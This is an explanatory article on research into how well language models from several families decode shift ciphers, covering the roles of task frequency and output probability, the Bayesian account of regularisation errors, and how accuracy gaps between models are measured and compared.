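# How accurately language models of different families and sizes decode shift ciphers

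## Shift ciphers and the two kinds of probability that affect decoding

A shift cipher replaces every letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, *a* becomes *b*, *b* becomes *c*, and *z* wraps round to *a*. The number of places is the shift value, k, which can be any whole number from 1 to 25. The cipher with shift value k is called rot-k, short for "rotate by k". The original message is the plaintext and the encoded message is the ciphertext. Anyone who knows the shift value can decode the ciphertext by hand, and there is only one correct answer.

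Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have been oddly unreliable at decoding shift ciphers, and the cipher's rule doesn't explain the pattern of their errors. The same model can decode one shift value fairly well and the next hardly at all, and it can succeed on ordinary sentences while failing on strange ones of the same length. Researchers first measured this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then on stronger successors and models from other companies. It is hard to tell whether the pattern fades as models get larger or better, partly because two different kinds of probability affect decoding and partly because a shrinking difference in scores can have more than one explanation.

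### The rule, by hand

A shift cipher numbers the letters from a = 0 to z = 25, adds the shift k to each letter's number, and subtracts 26 if the result is more than 25. In symbols, c = (p + k) mod 26, where p and c are the numbers of the plaintext and ciphertext letters and "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the word CAT and a shift of 3. C, A and T have the numbers 2, 0 and 19. Adding 3 to each gives 5, 3 and 22, which are F, D and W, so the ciphertext is FDW. Decoding subtracts 3 from each number, which gives 2, 0 and 19 again, the numbers for CAT.

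A shift cipher can also be decoded by moving forward through the alphabet. Moving 26 places forward returns to the same letter, so moving k places back lands on the same letter as moving 26 − k places forward. For FDW, that means moving forward 23 places. F becomes 5 + 23 = 28, and 28 − 26 = 2, which is C; D becomes 26, which wraps to 0, or A; W becomes 45, which wraps to 19, or T. Moving forward takes more steps than moving back for rot-3, but for rot-25 it replaces 25 steps back with one step forward. The fewest steps needed per letter is therefore the smaller of k and 26 − k, which peaks at k = 13. Because moving 13 places in either direction lands on the same letter, applying rot-13 twice returns the original message.

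This peak helps make the task useful to experimenters. Rot-13 would be the hardest shift if counting were the only difficulty, but it is also the shift people use most. If a model does best on rot-13, easy arithmetic is probably not the reason. As Prabhakar and colleagues point out, shift ciphers separate how complex a task is from how often it appears in a model's training data.

The experiments test whether models can apply a cipher rule they are given, not whether they can break a code. The prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) state the shift value, explain that each letter moves that many places forward, and give a short example ("Stay here!" alongside "Fgnl urer!"). The example also shows that capitals stay capitals and that spaces and punctuation do not change.

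### How common each shift is

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it from the Internet. Two kinds of probability in that text affect how well it decodes shift ciphers. Output probability is how likely the correct plaintext is as ordinary writing. Task frequency is how often a given shift value appears, which we can use to estimate how much the model trained on that cipher.

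An experimenter can vary output probability, which depends on the message, separately from task frequency, which depends on the cipher. Enciphering the same sentence with rot-13 and then with rot-12 changes only the task frequency, while enciphering a likely and an unlikely sentence, both with rot-13, changes only the output probability. The frequency gap is the drop in accuracy from a common shift to a rare one, and the probability gap is the drop from likely plaintexts to unlikely ones.

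The training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are not public, so McCoy and colleagues estimated task frequency from C4, a large public collection of web text. They searched it for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher", every form of "rot-N" from 1 to 25 with and without the hyphen, and the phrases "the next letter in the alphabet" and "the previous letter in the alphabet", which tend to appear with rot-1 and rot-25. They then read the results and removed false matches, such as a gene called ROT2 and a scheme called rot-5 that encodes digits. They counted each document once, however often it mentioned a cipher.

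Three shifts stood out, namely rot-13, rot-3 and rot-1. Rot-13 was by far the most common, with about 60 times as many mentions as rot-2 and over 100 times as many as rot-12. Each of the three has its own history. Rot-13 is a convention of online forums, where people use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers from readers who do not want them yet. Rot-3 is the cipher that Julius Caesar used, and writers who explain ciphers have followed him ever since. Rot-1 is the smallest possible shift and so the natural first illustration. (Augustus used it too, according to Suetonius, though this probably adds little to its popularity on the web.)

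These counts measure how often people mention a shift, but a model presumably learns more from seeing enciphered text. McCoy and colleagues tried to search for enciphered versions of common words, but these often matched unrelated strings. *Stop* under rot-25, for example, is *rsno*, which on the web refers to the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They therefore counted mentions instead, assuming that mentions track examples and that C4 resembles the models' training data. The second assumption could easily be somewhat wrong. Rot-13 appears mostly in forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in tutorials, so the three shifts would rank differently in a training set with a different mix of the two, though only a very unusual mix would make rot-12 common.

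### Likely and unlikely sentences

To vary output probability, McCoy and colleagues built three sets of 100 sentences. They drew the high-probability set from the 50 newest articles on Global Voices, an online news service, as of 16 June 2023, because the models were unlikely to have seen text that recent. They ranked the sentences using GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that assigns a probability to any text. Each sentence was ranked by its least probable word or word fragment, and sentences where that probability was higher were preferred. They also skipped sentences with unusual names, grammatical errors, or mentions of violence, death or sex.

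They made the medium-probability set by altering those same sentences with RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks. Working from left to right, they blanked out one piece of the sentence at a time and had RoBERTa replace it with another of the same number of characters. They took each replacement from a narrow band of RoBERTa's predictions, unlikely enough to be odd but not so unlikely as to break the grammar. They generated about 20 candidates per sentence and picked by hand the strangest one that was still grammatical. The low-probability set consists of the medium-probability sentences with all but the first and last words of each shuffled.

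| Set | Example | Mean log probability of plaintext | Mean log probability of rot-13 ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58.4 | −302.6 |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86.3 | −304.5 |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −144.5 | −306.9 |

The log probabilities are GPT-2's, averaged over each set. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical sentence in the medium set is about a trillion times less probable than one in the high set, and the drop from medium to low is far larger. The last column shows that the ciphertexts are about equally improbable in all three sets. Otherwise, a low score on the shuffled sentences might be due to an unusually difficult input rather than the answer. The sentences average 98.7 characters in every set, so the amount of decoding is the same.

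The medium and low sets contain the same words, so if a model decodes the medium sentences better, the rarity of individual words cannot be the reason. An obvious objection to the low set is that nobody sends messages like those, and a model that "corrects" one might be helping its user. This objection applies less to the medium set and to a fourth set, in which McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a news sentence to a similar but implausible one.

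### Why likelihood matters when the answer is fixed

One of those one-word changes turned the bridge sentence into "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4, decoding it from rot-13, returned "own". McCoy and colleagues explain errors of this kind with Bayes' rule. Treat the model's job as finding the output that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

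The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how probable this ciphertext would be if that output were the true plaintext. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the ciphertext. The best output has the highest product of the two.

The prior should not affect the decoding of an exact cipher. The true likelihood is 1 for the correct plaintext and 0 for every other, and multiplying 0 by even a very high prior gives 0. But a neural network learns its likelihoods from examples and is unlikely to learn them perfectly. If it gives a wrong answer a likelihood slightly above 0, the prior can affect the result.

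As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model must decode *bjy*, which is *owl* under rot-13, in a sentence where *own* is 1,000 times as probable as *owl*. *Own* would be encoded as *bja*, so only the third letter separates the two words. Suppose also that the model reads letters fairly well, giving a final *y* a likelihood of 0.9 if the plaintext letter was *l* and 0.02 if it was *n*. The letter evidence then favours *owl* by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 to 1. The prior odds favour *own* by 1,000 to 1, so *own* wins by 1,000 / 45, or about 22 to 1. The model therefore produces the wrong word even though the letter evidence favoured *l* well over *n*.

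If the model reads letters more accurately, with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.00001, the letter evidence favors *owl* by 99,900 to 1. The prior reduces those odds to about 100 to 1, so the correct word is still the more probable one. The two words are equally probable when the letter evidence is 1,000 to 1, because that exactly offsets the prior.

If the true plaintext were *own*, the prior would favour the right word. With the same error rates, the weaker letter reader would then favour *own* by 45,000 to 1. The weaker reader therefore puts nearly 100% of its probability on the right word when that word is *own* and about 4% when it is *owl*. For the better reader, the figures are nearly 100% and about 99%, so the gap between the likely and unlikely words almost disappears even though both readers have the same prior. This is the main reason to expect a smaller probability gap in models that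 decode letters better.

This expectation could fail for two reasons. First, a stronger model may well have a stronger prior too, since predicting text well largely means assigning sharper odds. If the odds against *owl* rose from 1,000 to 1 to a million to 1, the model that reads letters better would again get the word wrong, favoring the wrong answer by about 10 to 1. The gap therefore shrinks only if letter reading improves faster than the prior sharpens.

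The second is that the gap need not shrink steadily. A model that can hardly read the cipher will fail on likely and unlikely sentences alike, so its gap will be close to zero. As its letter reading improves, it should get the likely sentences right first, because the prior helps correct its remaining errors, and the gap widens. The gap narrows again later, as the model starts to get the unlikely sentences right too. Two models might therefore have equally small gaps even though one can hardly read the cipher and the other reads it well.

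The same argument covers task frequency. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the 2023 work, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reason that a model which has seen few examples of a shift will have noisier likelihoods for it. On this account, a rare shift weakens the evidence from the letters, so the prior has more influence on the output. In the extreme case, the model gets no information from the ciphertext and should produce some very probable piece of English, such as a famous quotation.

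Their argument describes the problem that the model has to solve, and they do not claim that the model actually computes a likelihood and a prior and multiplies them. Any system that solves this problem imperfectly should make errors in the same direction. They add that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, so the prediction does not depend on the fine details of next-word training.

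### Comparing one model's gap with another's

The simplest way to measure a gap in accuracy is to subtract one score from the other. When answering directly, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. This difference shows how many more failures to expect on unusual text.

Scores have less room to differ near the ends of the percentage scale, however, so a small gap in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that output probability has mostly stopped mattering. Suppose a stronger model scores 98% on likely sentences and 88% on unlikely ones. Its gap is 10 points, about a quarter of GPT-4's, but it still fails six times as often on the unlikely sentences (12 failures in 100 against 2).

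Log-odds correct for this. The odds of success are the accuracy divided by the failure rate, so 51% is 51/49, or 1.04, and 13% is 13/87, or 0.15. GPT-4's odds on likely sentences are therefore about 7 times its odds on unlikely ones. For the imaginary model the odds are 49 and 7.3, a ratio of 6.7. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.94 and 1.90, so the gap in log-odds is almost the same for both models. McCoy and colleagues and Prabhakar and colleagues use logistic regression, which works on this scale, to test whether probability has a real effect. Neither measure is the correct one in general. Percentage points measure the practical effect on accuracy, while log-odds come closer to measuring whether the underlying sensitivity is still there, so anyone who claims that the gap "shrank" should specify which measure they are using.

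An accuracy of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, and changing the scale doesn't help much near those extremes. If a model scores close to 0% on everything, a floor effect hides any difference between conditions, however strongly probability affects the model. McCoy and colleagues ran into this with two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, which scored 0% on most of the tasks, so no meaningful trend could appear. Those scores don't show that small models are immune to probability.

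A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale, and it is easier to misread because near-perfect scores look like a solved problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found this effect with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. Its rot-13 and rot-12 scores were about the same on likely sentences, but on less likely sentences, where it made more errors, it scored higher on rot-13. Researchers can therefore use harder examples, or they can measure effort instead of accuracy by counting how much text the model generates to reach its answer. That amount can differ between two conditions even when the scores do not.

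Sampling noise also makes small differences between gaps hard to detect. With 100 sentences per set, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Comparing two models' gaps involves four accuracies, which raises the standard error to as much as 10 points if the samples are independent. The models usually decode the same sentences, which should reduce the noise somewhat, but a difference of less than 15 or 20 points between two models' gaps is still weak evidence that the gaps really differ. The sentence sets also suit some models better than others, because McCoy and colleagues matched the three sets for length in the tokens (words or fragments of words) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use. Other model families split text differently, so the lengths may match less closely for them.

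Developers do not publish the sizes of most closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service. McCoy and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as similar to GPT-4 but smaller, and they use the pair to look at the effect of scale. The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI has not published the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a network learns) for either model, and the two may also differ in training data and methods. Prabhakar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta whose name gives its size, 405 billion parameters, unlike the names of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in the same study. So when a comparison between closed models seems to show the effect of size, the "larger" model is often known only to be later and stronger. If a later model scores better on rot-12, we can't tell from the score alone whether the improvement comes from its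 size, more cipher tutorials in its training text, or training in step-by-step reasoning.

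## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering directly

The first measurements date from 2023, when McCoy and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613. OpenAI has released many stronger models since, so these scores are a historical baseline. The researchers used direct prompting, asking for the decoded message without asking for intermediate steps. Each prompt stated the shift value and gave one worked example. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0, so the model always picked the most probable one.

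An answer counted as correct only if it matched the plaintext exactly, apart from quotation marks at either end. This standard is strict because the sentences average 98.7 characters, perhaps 80 of them letters. A model that decoded each letter independently with 99% accuracy would get only about 45% of sentences right, and with 95% accuracy, fewer than 2%. A score near zero could therefore come from a model that decodes most letters correctly or from one that decodes none, and we have to look at the wrong answers to tell which.

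Both models process text as tokens, so they might have failed because they couldn't tell which letters a token contains. McCoy and colleagues checked this by asking them to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-4 got 99.9% right (its one mistake was *beckend* for *backend*), and GPT-3.5 got 99.8% if answers with hyphens instead of the requested spaces are counted as correct. This shows that the models know how ordinary words are spelled, but it is weaker evidence that they know the letters in ciphertext tokens, because ciphertext breaks into odd fragments. The sentences average about 46 tokens in rot-13, against about 20 in plain English.

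### Accuracy at each shift value

McCoy and colleagues enciphered the 100 high-probability news sentences with every shift from 1 to 25. The table gives the results for six of these shifts and the smallest number of places each letter has to move, counting in either direction.

| Shift | Fewest steps per letter | Common on the web? | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 1 | yes | 0% | 82% |
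| rot-2 | 2 | no | 0% | 2% |
| rot-3 | 3 | yes | 0% | 76% |
| rot-12 | 12 | no | 0% | under 3% |
| rot-13 | 13 | yes | 21% | 51% |
| rot-25 | 1 | no | 0% | under 3% |

The shifts missing from the table are all rare, and their results resemble those for rot-12. GPT-3.5 scored 0% on each of them, and GPT-4 decoded at most 2% of sentences correctly on any of them.

GPT-4's accuracy drops from 82% on rot-1 to 2% on rot-2, then rises to 76% on rot-3. If counting through the alphabet were the main difficulty, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. Both models also did much better on rot-13, which needs the most counting, than on rot-12, which needs one step less. Rot-25 should be about as easy as rot-1, because decoding it takes a single step forward per letter. GPT-4 might miss this shortcut and try to count 25 places back, but that wouldn't explain its low accuracy on rot-2. The sentences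 were the same at every shift, so their content can't explain the differences either.

McCoy and colleagues compared rot-13 with rot-2 in a logistic regression, controlling for the length and probability of the ciphertext and the plaintext. The shift value had a significant effect for GPT-4 (p < 10⁻⁷) and for GPT-3.5 (p < 0.01). Because GPT-3.5 had no correct rot-2 answers, an ordinary logistic regression would give no finite estimate of the effect, as the fit keeps improving the larger the estimate gets. They therefore added a weak prior assumption that very large effects are unlikely. In the journal version, they used rot-12 as the rare shift instead, and the difference from rot-13 was again significant for both models. Rot-12 is probably the better choice, since it needs almost as much counting as rot-13.

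Frequency does not explain everything in the table, though. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two common shifts, scoring 25 points lower than on rot-3. With 100 sentences per shift, that difference is too large to be sampling noise, although the 6-point difference between rot-1 and rot-3 could easily be noise.

McCoy and colleagues call this result unclear and suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does, perhaps with more tutorials, where rot-1 and rot-3 appear, relative to forum posts, where rot-13 appears. Tutorials usually print the plaintext next to the ciphertext, while forum spoilers usually appear only in cipher. One tutorial might therefore teach a model more than several forum posts, in which case counting mentions would overstate how much useful training a model gets on rot-13.

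GPT-3.5 decoded some rot-13 text but no rot-1 or rot-3, whereas GPT-4 was least accurate on rot-13. If GPT-4 learned the small shifts from tutorials and GPT-3.5 trained on similar text, it's odd that GPT-3.5 didn't learn them too. The training data may have differed, or a stronger model may learn more from a few explicit examples, but outsiders can't check either explanation.

Counting may still matter, but only among shifts that a model has seen often enough to attempt. This would fit both the order of GPT-4's accuracies on the common shifts (82%, 76% and 51%) and its failure on rot-2. Prabhakar and colleagues later found that memorisation and the number of steps both affect GPT-4's accuracy when it writes out its reasoning. That makes the idea more plausible, though the model may work differently when it answers directly.

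### Likely and unlikely plaintexts

McCoy and colleagues measured the effect of output probability by keeping the cipher at rot-13 and varying the sentences. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the news sentences to 13% on the shuffled, low-probability ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 21% on the news sentences and also fell as the plaintexts became less likely.

One of GPT-4's errors on the medium-probability set may show it choosing a more natural word over the correct one. The original news sentence was about "the resolution of conflicts", and the altered version began "All escalation of functions". GPT-4 decoded this as "All escalation of conflicts". The prompt did not contain the original sentence, but *conflicts* is much more natural than *functions* after *escalation of*, and the two words have the same number of letters.

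The three sets also differ slightly in token count and ciphertext probability, so McCoy and colleagues again used a logistic regression to separate these factors. The effect of plaintext probability remained, with p < 10⁻⁴ for GPT-3.5 and p < 10⁻⁷ for GPT-4. A model that gets few answers right in any condition gives the regression less evidence of an effect, so GPT-4's smaller p-value does not mean that probability affects it more.

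The researchers' encoding experiment helps to test whether odd sentences are harder for models in any task, both when they read them and when they write them. The models received the same three sets of sentences in plain English and had to convert them to rot-13, so the odd sentences were now in the prompt and the correct output was always gibberish. GPT-4 got 21% of the high-probability sentences right, 10% of the medium ones and 11% of the low ones. The gap between high and low was 10 points, compared with 38 for decoding.

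Part of that narrowing comes from the lower starting point, but not all of it. GPT-4's odds of success were about 7 times as high on likely sentences as on unlikely ones when it decoded them, and only about twice as high when it encoded them. Odd sentences do seem to be somewhat harder to read, but GPT-4 had much more trouble writing them. (GPT-3.5 scored between 2% and 5% on encoding, too low for any difference to show.)

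Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, so the two tasks differ only in whether the input or the output is English. Yet on the news sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% for decoding and 21% for encoding, and GPT-3.5 scored 21% and 2%. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the probability of the output matters more than the probability of the input. But length could account for some of the drop, because encoding a sentence requires more than twice as many output tokens as decoding it, and a single error makes the answer wrong.

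### Changing one word

Models may decode unlikely sentences less accurately because they lean towards probable text, but there could be other explanations. McCoy and colleagues therefore designed a test in which their account predicts not only that a model will fail but also which wrong answer it will give. The test uses the set of news sentences with one word changed, enciphered in rot-13. Each new word was at most two single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the original.

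A model that favours probable text should tend to restore the original word. McCoy and colleagues call this regularisation, and both models did it more often than they gave the correct answer. This held whether the researchers compared whole sentences or only the changed word. GPT-4 turned names that "were chanted for security reasons" into names that "were changed", a plan to collaborate with *otters* into one to collaborate with *others*, and a very *beige* responsibility into a very *big* one. The change from *owl* to *own* also comes from this test.

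Random misreading would not produce this pattern. A model that sometimes confused letters would turn *own* into *owl* about as often as *owl* into *own*, and most of its mistakes wouldn't be words. GPT-4 also dropped letters in some substitutions. For example, it replaced *monument* with *moment*, which is two letters shorter, and wrote "I will not give up even for a moment".

The *chanted* example is ambiguous because a model could produce *changed* by copying one letter of the ciphertext without decoding it. Rot-13 turns *t* into *g*, so the ciphertext, *punagrq*, has a *g* in the same position as *changed*. Copying can't explain the error on *owl*, whose ciphertext, *bjy*, contains no *n*.

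GPT-4 did not always substitute the likelier word. It correctly decoded "our mail challenge", where *main* would have been the natural word, but still got the sentence wrong because it had written *relationships* for *relationship* earlier on. McCoy and colleagues note that regularisation helps when the unlikely word really is a typing error, and that earlier researchers had seen models correct typos in sentences they were supposed to repeat exactly. They suspect that people decoding these messages would often make the same substitutions, although they did not test any people.

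### How the errors change with the shift

GPT-4's wrong answers in rot-13 were usually close to the right ones. McCoy and colleagues measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, and found that it averaged 3.4. About half of the answers were exactly right, so the wrong ones must have been off by about seven characters on average. In one wrong answer, "independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" became "impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis".

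For rot-10, the average edit distance of GPT-4's answers was 68.4, in sentences of about 99 characters. Two unrelated English sentences of that length would probably be about as far apart. Most of GPT-4's answers therefore had little to do with the message, so the strict scoring doesn't explain its low score.

Many of the wrong answers were famous sayings. A sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper was decoded as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. Another answer was the typing exercise about the quick brown fox, with a sheep added in the background, and a third was a motivational line about excellence and habit often attributed to Aristotle. The Bayesian argument predicts such errors as an extreme case.

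GPT-4 did make some use of these ciphertexts, though. A shift cipher leaves spaces and punctuation alone, so word lengths stay visible. When the message was "But this time, there may also be another reason" in rot-8, GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent." Six of its eight words have the same length as the word in the same position in the message, and the misplaced comma after *you* is where the original has one. McCoy and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Here, GPT-4 seems to have fitted a plausible sentence to the message's word lengths and punctuation without decoding its letters.

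The errors on rot-2 look different. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". The short, common words are all correct, and two of the four wrong words start with the same letter as the right ones (*decision* and *decryption*, *political* and *programming*). GPT-4 evidently decoded a good part of this message, even though its accuracy on rot-2 was as close to zero as on rot-10.

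In the same example, *decision* became *decryption*, which is a different kind of error. *Decryption* is a much rarer word, so a general preference for probable words can't explain the change. In another rot-2 answer, a *city council* became a *code breaker*. McCoy and colleagues attribute these words to the prompt, which mentions ciphers and decoding and so makes related words more likely. GPT-2's estimates of output probability do not capture this effect because they are calculated for each sentence on its own.

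GPT-4's own difficulty ratings also did not help identify its errors. In September 2023 the researchers gave five rot-10 messages to the version of GPT-4 in OpenAI's chat interface, and it got all five wrong. When they then asked it to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10, it answered 1 every time.

### The claim about scale

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task in the study, but it was still sensitive to task frequency and output probability. McCoy and colleagues concluded that scaling may improve overall performance without fully removing the influence of probability. The two models share a tokenizer, so tokenization doesn't explain the difference between them, but they may differ in ways other than size.

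There is good evidence that the pattern persists in the stronger model. GPT-4 scored 51% on likely rot-13 sentences and 13% on unlikely ones, which leaves little doubt that output probability affects accuracy. Its scores of 76% on rot-3 and 2% on rot-2 are even stronger evidence that the particular shift matters. GPT-4 did worse on unlikely rot-13 sentences than GPT-3.5 did on likely ones.

The probability gap was wider for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 in percentage points, but it may not have been wider in log-odds. GPT-4's gap was 38 points, while GPT-3.5's could not exceed 21 because it decoded only 21% of the likely sentences correctly. The difference could simply reflect GPT-3.5's low accuracy on likely sentences, which limited how much lower it could score on unlikely ones. If GPT-3.5 decoded about 4% of the unlikely sentences, the two models' gaps in log-odds would be equal, and with 100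 sentences per set, a few more or fewer correct answers would change which model looked more sensitive.

GPT-3.5's zero scores are a bigger problem for comparing the gap between common and rare shifts. Accuracy was higher on rot-13 than on rot-2 by 21 points for GPT-3.5 and 49 for GPT-4, so the gap again appears to widen. But GPT-3.5 scored zero on every shift except rot-13, so that one score is the only evidence that it resembles GPT-4 in doing better on common shifts. We can't tell whether it found rot-3 any easier than rot-12.

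GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 very unevenly. It gained 82 points on rot-1, 76 on rot-3 and 30 on rot-13, but almost nothing on the 22 rare shifts. A model that had learned a general method for shifting letters should also have improved on rare shifts such as rot-2. GPT-4 therefore had not learned such a method, or at least not one it could use without writing out the steps.

Neither model scored near zero on another task in the same study. McCoy and colleagues asked both models to form a word from the first letters of seven other words, and varied how common the resulting word was. GPT-3.5 scored 39% when the answer was a common word and 18% when it was a rare one, while GPT-4 scored 76% and 67%, with 1,000 examples for each score. The gap was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and 9 for GPT-4, and it was also smaller for GPT-4 in log-odds. The effect of probability was still significant for GPT-4, as the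 claim about scale predicts, but it was clearly weaker. GPT-4's wider gap on ciphers may therefore reflect how badly GPT-3.5 decoded them, and a model much stronger than GPT-4 could show a narrower gap.

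## Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on the same sentences

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI and share a tokenizer, so the pattern in their scores might have been peculiar to that company's models. In the 2024 journal version of their study, McCoy and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (claude-3-opus-20240229), Meta's Llama 3 (llama-3-70b-chat-hf) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro (gemini-1.0-pro-001). They ran Claude and Gemini through their developers' services and Llama through together.ai, which hosts open models. They again used direct prompting and a temperature of 0.

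The study includes only one model from each family, so the results can't show how accuracy changes with size within a family. Only Meta has published its model's size, which is 70 billion parameters. Opus was the most capable of the three Claude 3 models at release, while Gemini 1.0 Pro was the middle model of Google's three, so Gemini's scores are weak evidence of what Google's best model could do.

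### Accuracy by shift value and by sentence

Unlike either OpenAI model, Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, but its accuracy still peaked at rot-13. Llama 3 scored close to 0% on every shift, with a small peak at rot-13, and Gemini 1.0 had no peak. McCoy and colleagues present these results as curves, so the table describes the shape of each added model's curve.

| Model | Accuracy across the 25 shifts | Rot-13 better than rot-12? | Likely plaintexts better than unlikely ones (rot-13)? |
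|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21% on rot-13, 0% elsewhere | yes | yes |
| GPT-4 | 51% to 82% on rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13, under 3% elsewhere | yes | yes |
| Claude 3 | good on some rare shifts, peak at rot-13 | yes | yes |
| Llama 3 | near 0%, small peak at rot-13 | no test | yes |
| Gemini 1.0 | near 0%, no peak | no test | no (0% in all three sets) |

Every "yes" in the table is statistically significant, at P < 0.01 for the two shifts and P < 0.05 for output probability. These P-values are the chance of a difference at least that large if the shift, or the probability of the plaintext, had no effect on accuracy.

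Output probability had a significant effect on Llama 3, even though the model got almost nothing right. A handful of correct answers can be enough for significance if they all fall in the same set. Suppose a model decoded only three of the 300 sentences, and all three were high-probability ones. If probability made no difference, the chance of all three coming from that set would be (100/300) × (99/299) × (98/298), or about 3.6%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. McCoy and colleagues used a regression that also controls for length and ciphertext probability, but a few answers can matter just as much there. Llama 3's result is therefore decent evidence that it favours likely plaintexts, though it doesn't show how strongly. The result also fits the Bayesian argument that a model which can barely decode a cipher should get the likely sentences right first.

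Gemini 1.0 got none of the 100 likely sentences right. A model with a true accuracy of 3% would have got at least one right about 95% of the time, so Gemini's true accuracy was probably below that, and its accuracy on unlikely sentences could hardly be lower. Because of this floor effect, we can't tell from the cipher scores whether probability influences Gemini 1.0. McCoy and colleagues also measured the effect of output probability on four other tasks, including reversing a list of words, and Gemini 1.0 did significantly better on likely outputs in all of them. In their later paper on o1-preview, they describe all these models as sensitive to output probability across four tasks, including shift ciphers, but for Gemini 1.0 the results support this only for the other three.

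The newer models may also have had an advantage on the likely sentences. Claude 3 and Llama 3 came out in 2024, so their training text could include the June 2023 news articles that were too recent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that had memorized a sentence would give it a much higher prior probability than GPT-2's estimate, which would widen the probability gap. Memorization would not explain the peak at rot-13, because the sentences are the same at every shift.

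### Rot-13 against rot-12

McCoy and colleagues compared rot-13 with rot-12 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 to test the effect of the shift value. They left out Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 because both scored near 0% on every shift, which would have made the comparison uninformative. All three models decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-12.

The switch from rot-2, the rare shift used in the 2023 preprint, makes little difference for GPT-4, which failed on every rare shift. It could matter a good deal for Claude 3, because its accuracy varied among the rare shifts and its frequency gap therefore depends on which one we compare with rot-13. An average over all 22 rare shifts would measure Claude 3's overall gap better than this single pair of shifts does.

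Rot-13 also has an advantage over rot-12 because moving a letter 13 places in either direction gives the same result. The prompt explains that the cipher moves letters forward, so the model has to move them back. If it moves them forward by mistake, it still decodes rot-13 correctly, but with rot-12 it ends up 24 places from the plaintext and gets every letter wrong. A model that could shift letters well but sometimes confused the direction would therefore do better on rot-13 even if it had seen all the shifts equally often.

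The encoding results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Encoding moves letters forward, as the prompt describes, so there is no direction to reverse. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were still significantly better at rot-13 than at rot-12 (P < 0.01). GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference, but it scored close to 0% on both. The symmetry of rot-13 could also help during training, since encoding and decoding examples use the same letter pairs. A model would then get more practice from each rot-13 example than from an example of another shift, in addition to seeing more rot-13 examples.

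### What Claude 3's accuracy on rare shifts implies

Because Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had a more generalisable decoding strategy than the other models. This seems likely, but Claude 3's training text may instead have contained more examples of those shifts. It could then have learned several separate ciphers without learning the rule that connects them.

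An informal blog post, *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), describes how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, could learn one shift at a time. If a particular shift came up often enough in training, the model could store it in its weights. It would need an internal representation of each token's spelling, and even a single attention head (a component that carries information from one position in the text to another) might then be enough to shift the letters. According to the post, most leading models by then could read and write shifts such as 1, −1, 2 and 3 fluently, presumably because these appear in their training data. But rot-2 and rot-25 (a shift of −1) are both rare in C4, and GPT-4 could decode neither. If the post is right about both the fluency and its cause, stronger models may need far fewer examples than GPT-4 to learn a shift.

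The curve across all 25 shifts can help distinguish the two explanations. If Claude 3 counted through the alphabet, its accuracy should fall fairly smoothly as the number of steps rises, whereas if it had learned separate ciphers, its accuracy should vary with the number of examples it had seen of each. Claude 3 did well on only some of the rare shifts, which suggests that its method was not fully general. Counting also can't explain the peak at rot-13.

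Claude 3 may well have had both a general method for decoding shift ciphers and more training on rot-13 than on other shifts. Learning a general method need not close the accuracy gap between common and rare shifts, because a model could decode any shift fairly accurately and still be more accurate on the one most common in its training data.

Exact-match scoring makes a small advantage of this kind look large. Suppose a model reads 99.5% of letters correctly in rot-13 and 98% in rot-12, and its errors are independent. It would get an entire 80-letter sentence right 67% of the time in rot-13 and 20% of the time in rot-12, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points per letter becomes 47 points per sentence. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads one letter often gets the rest of the word wrong too, but the scoring would still magnify the difference.

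For the same reason, differences between families may look larger than they are. Llama 3's scores are near zero, but we can't tell how many letters it decoded correctly without seeing its wrong answers.

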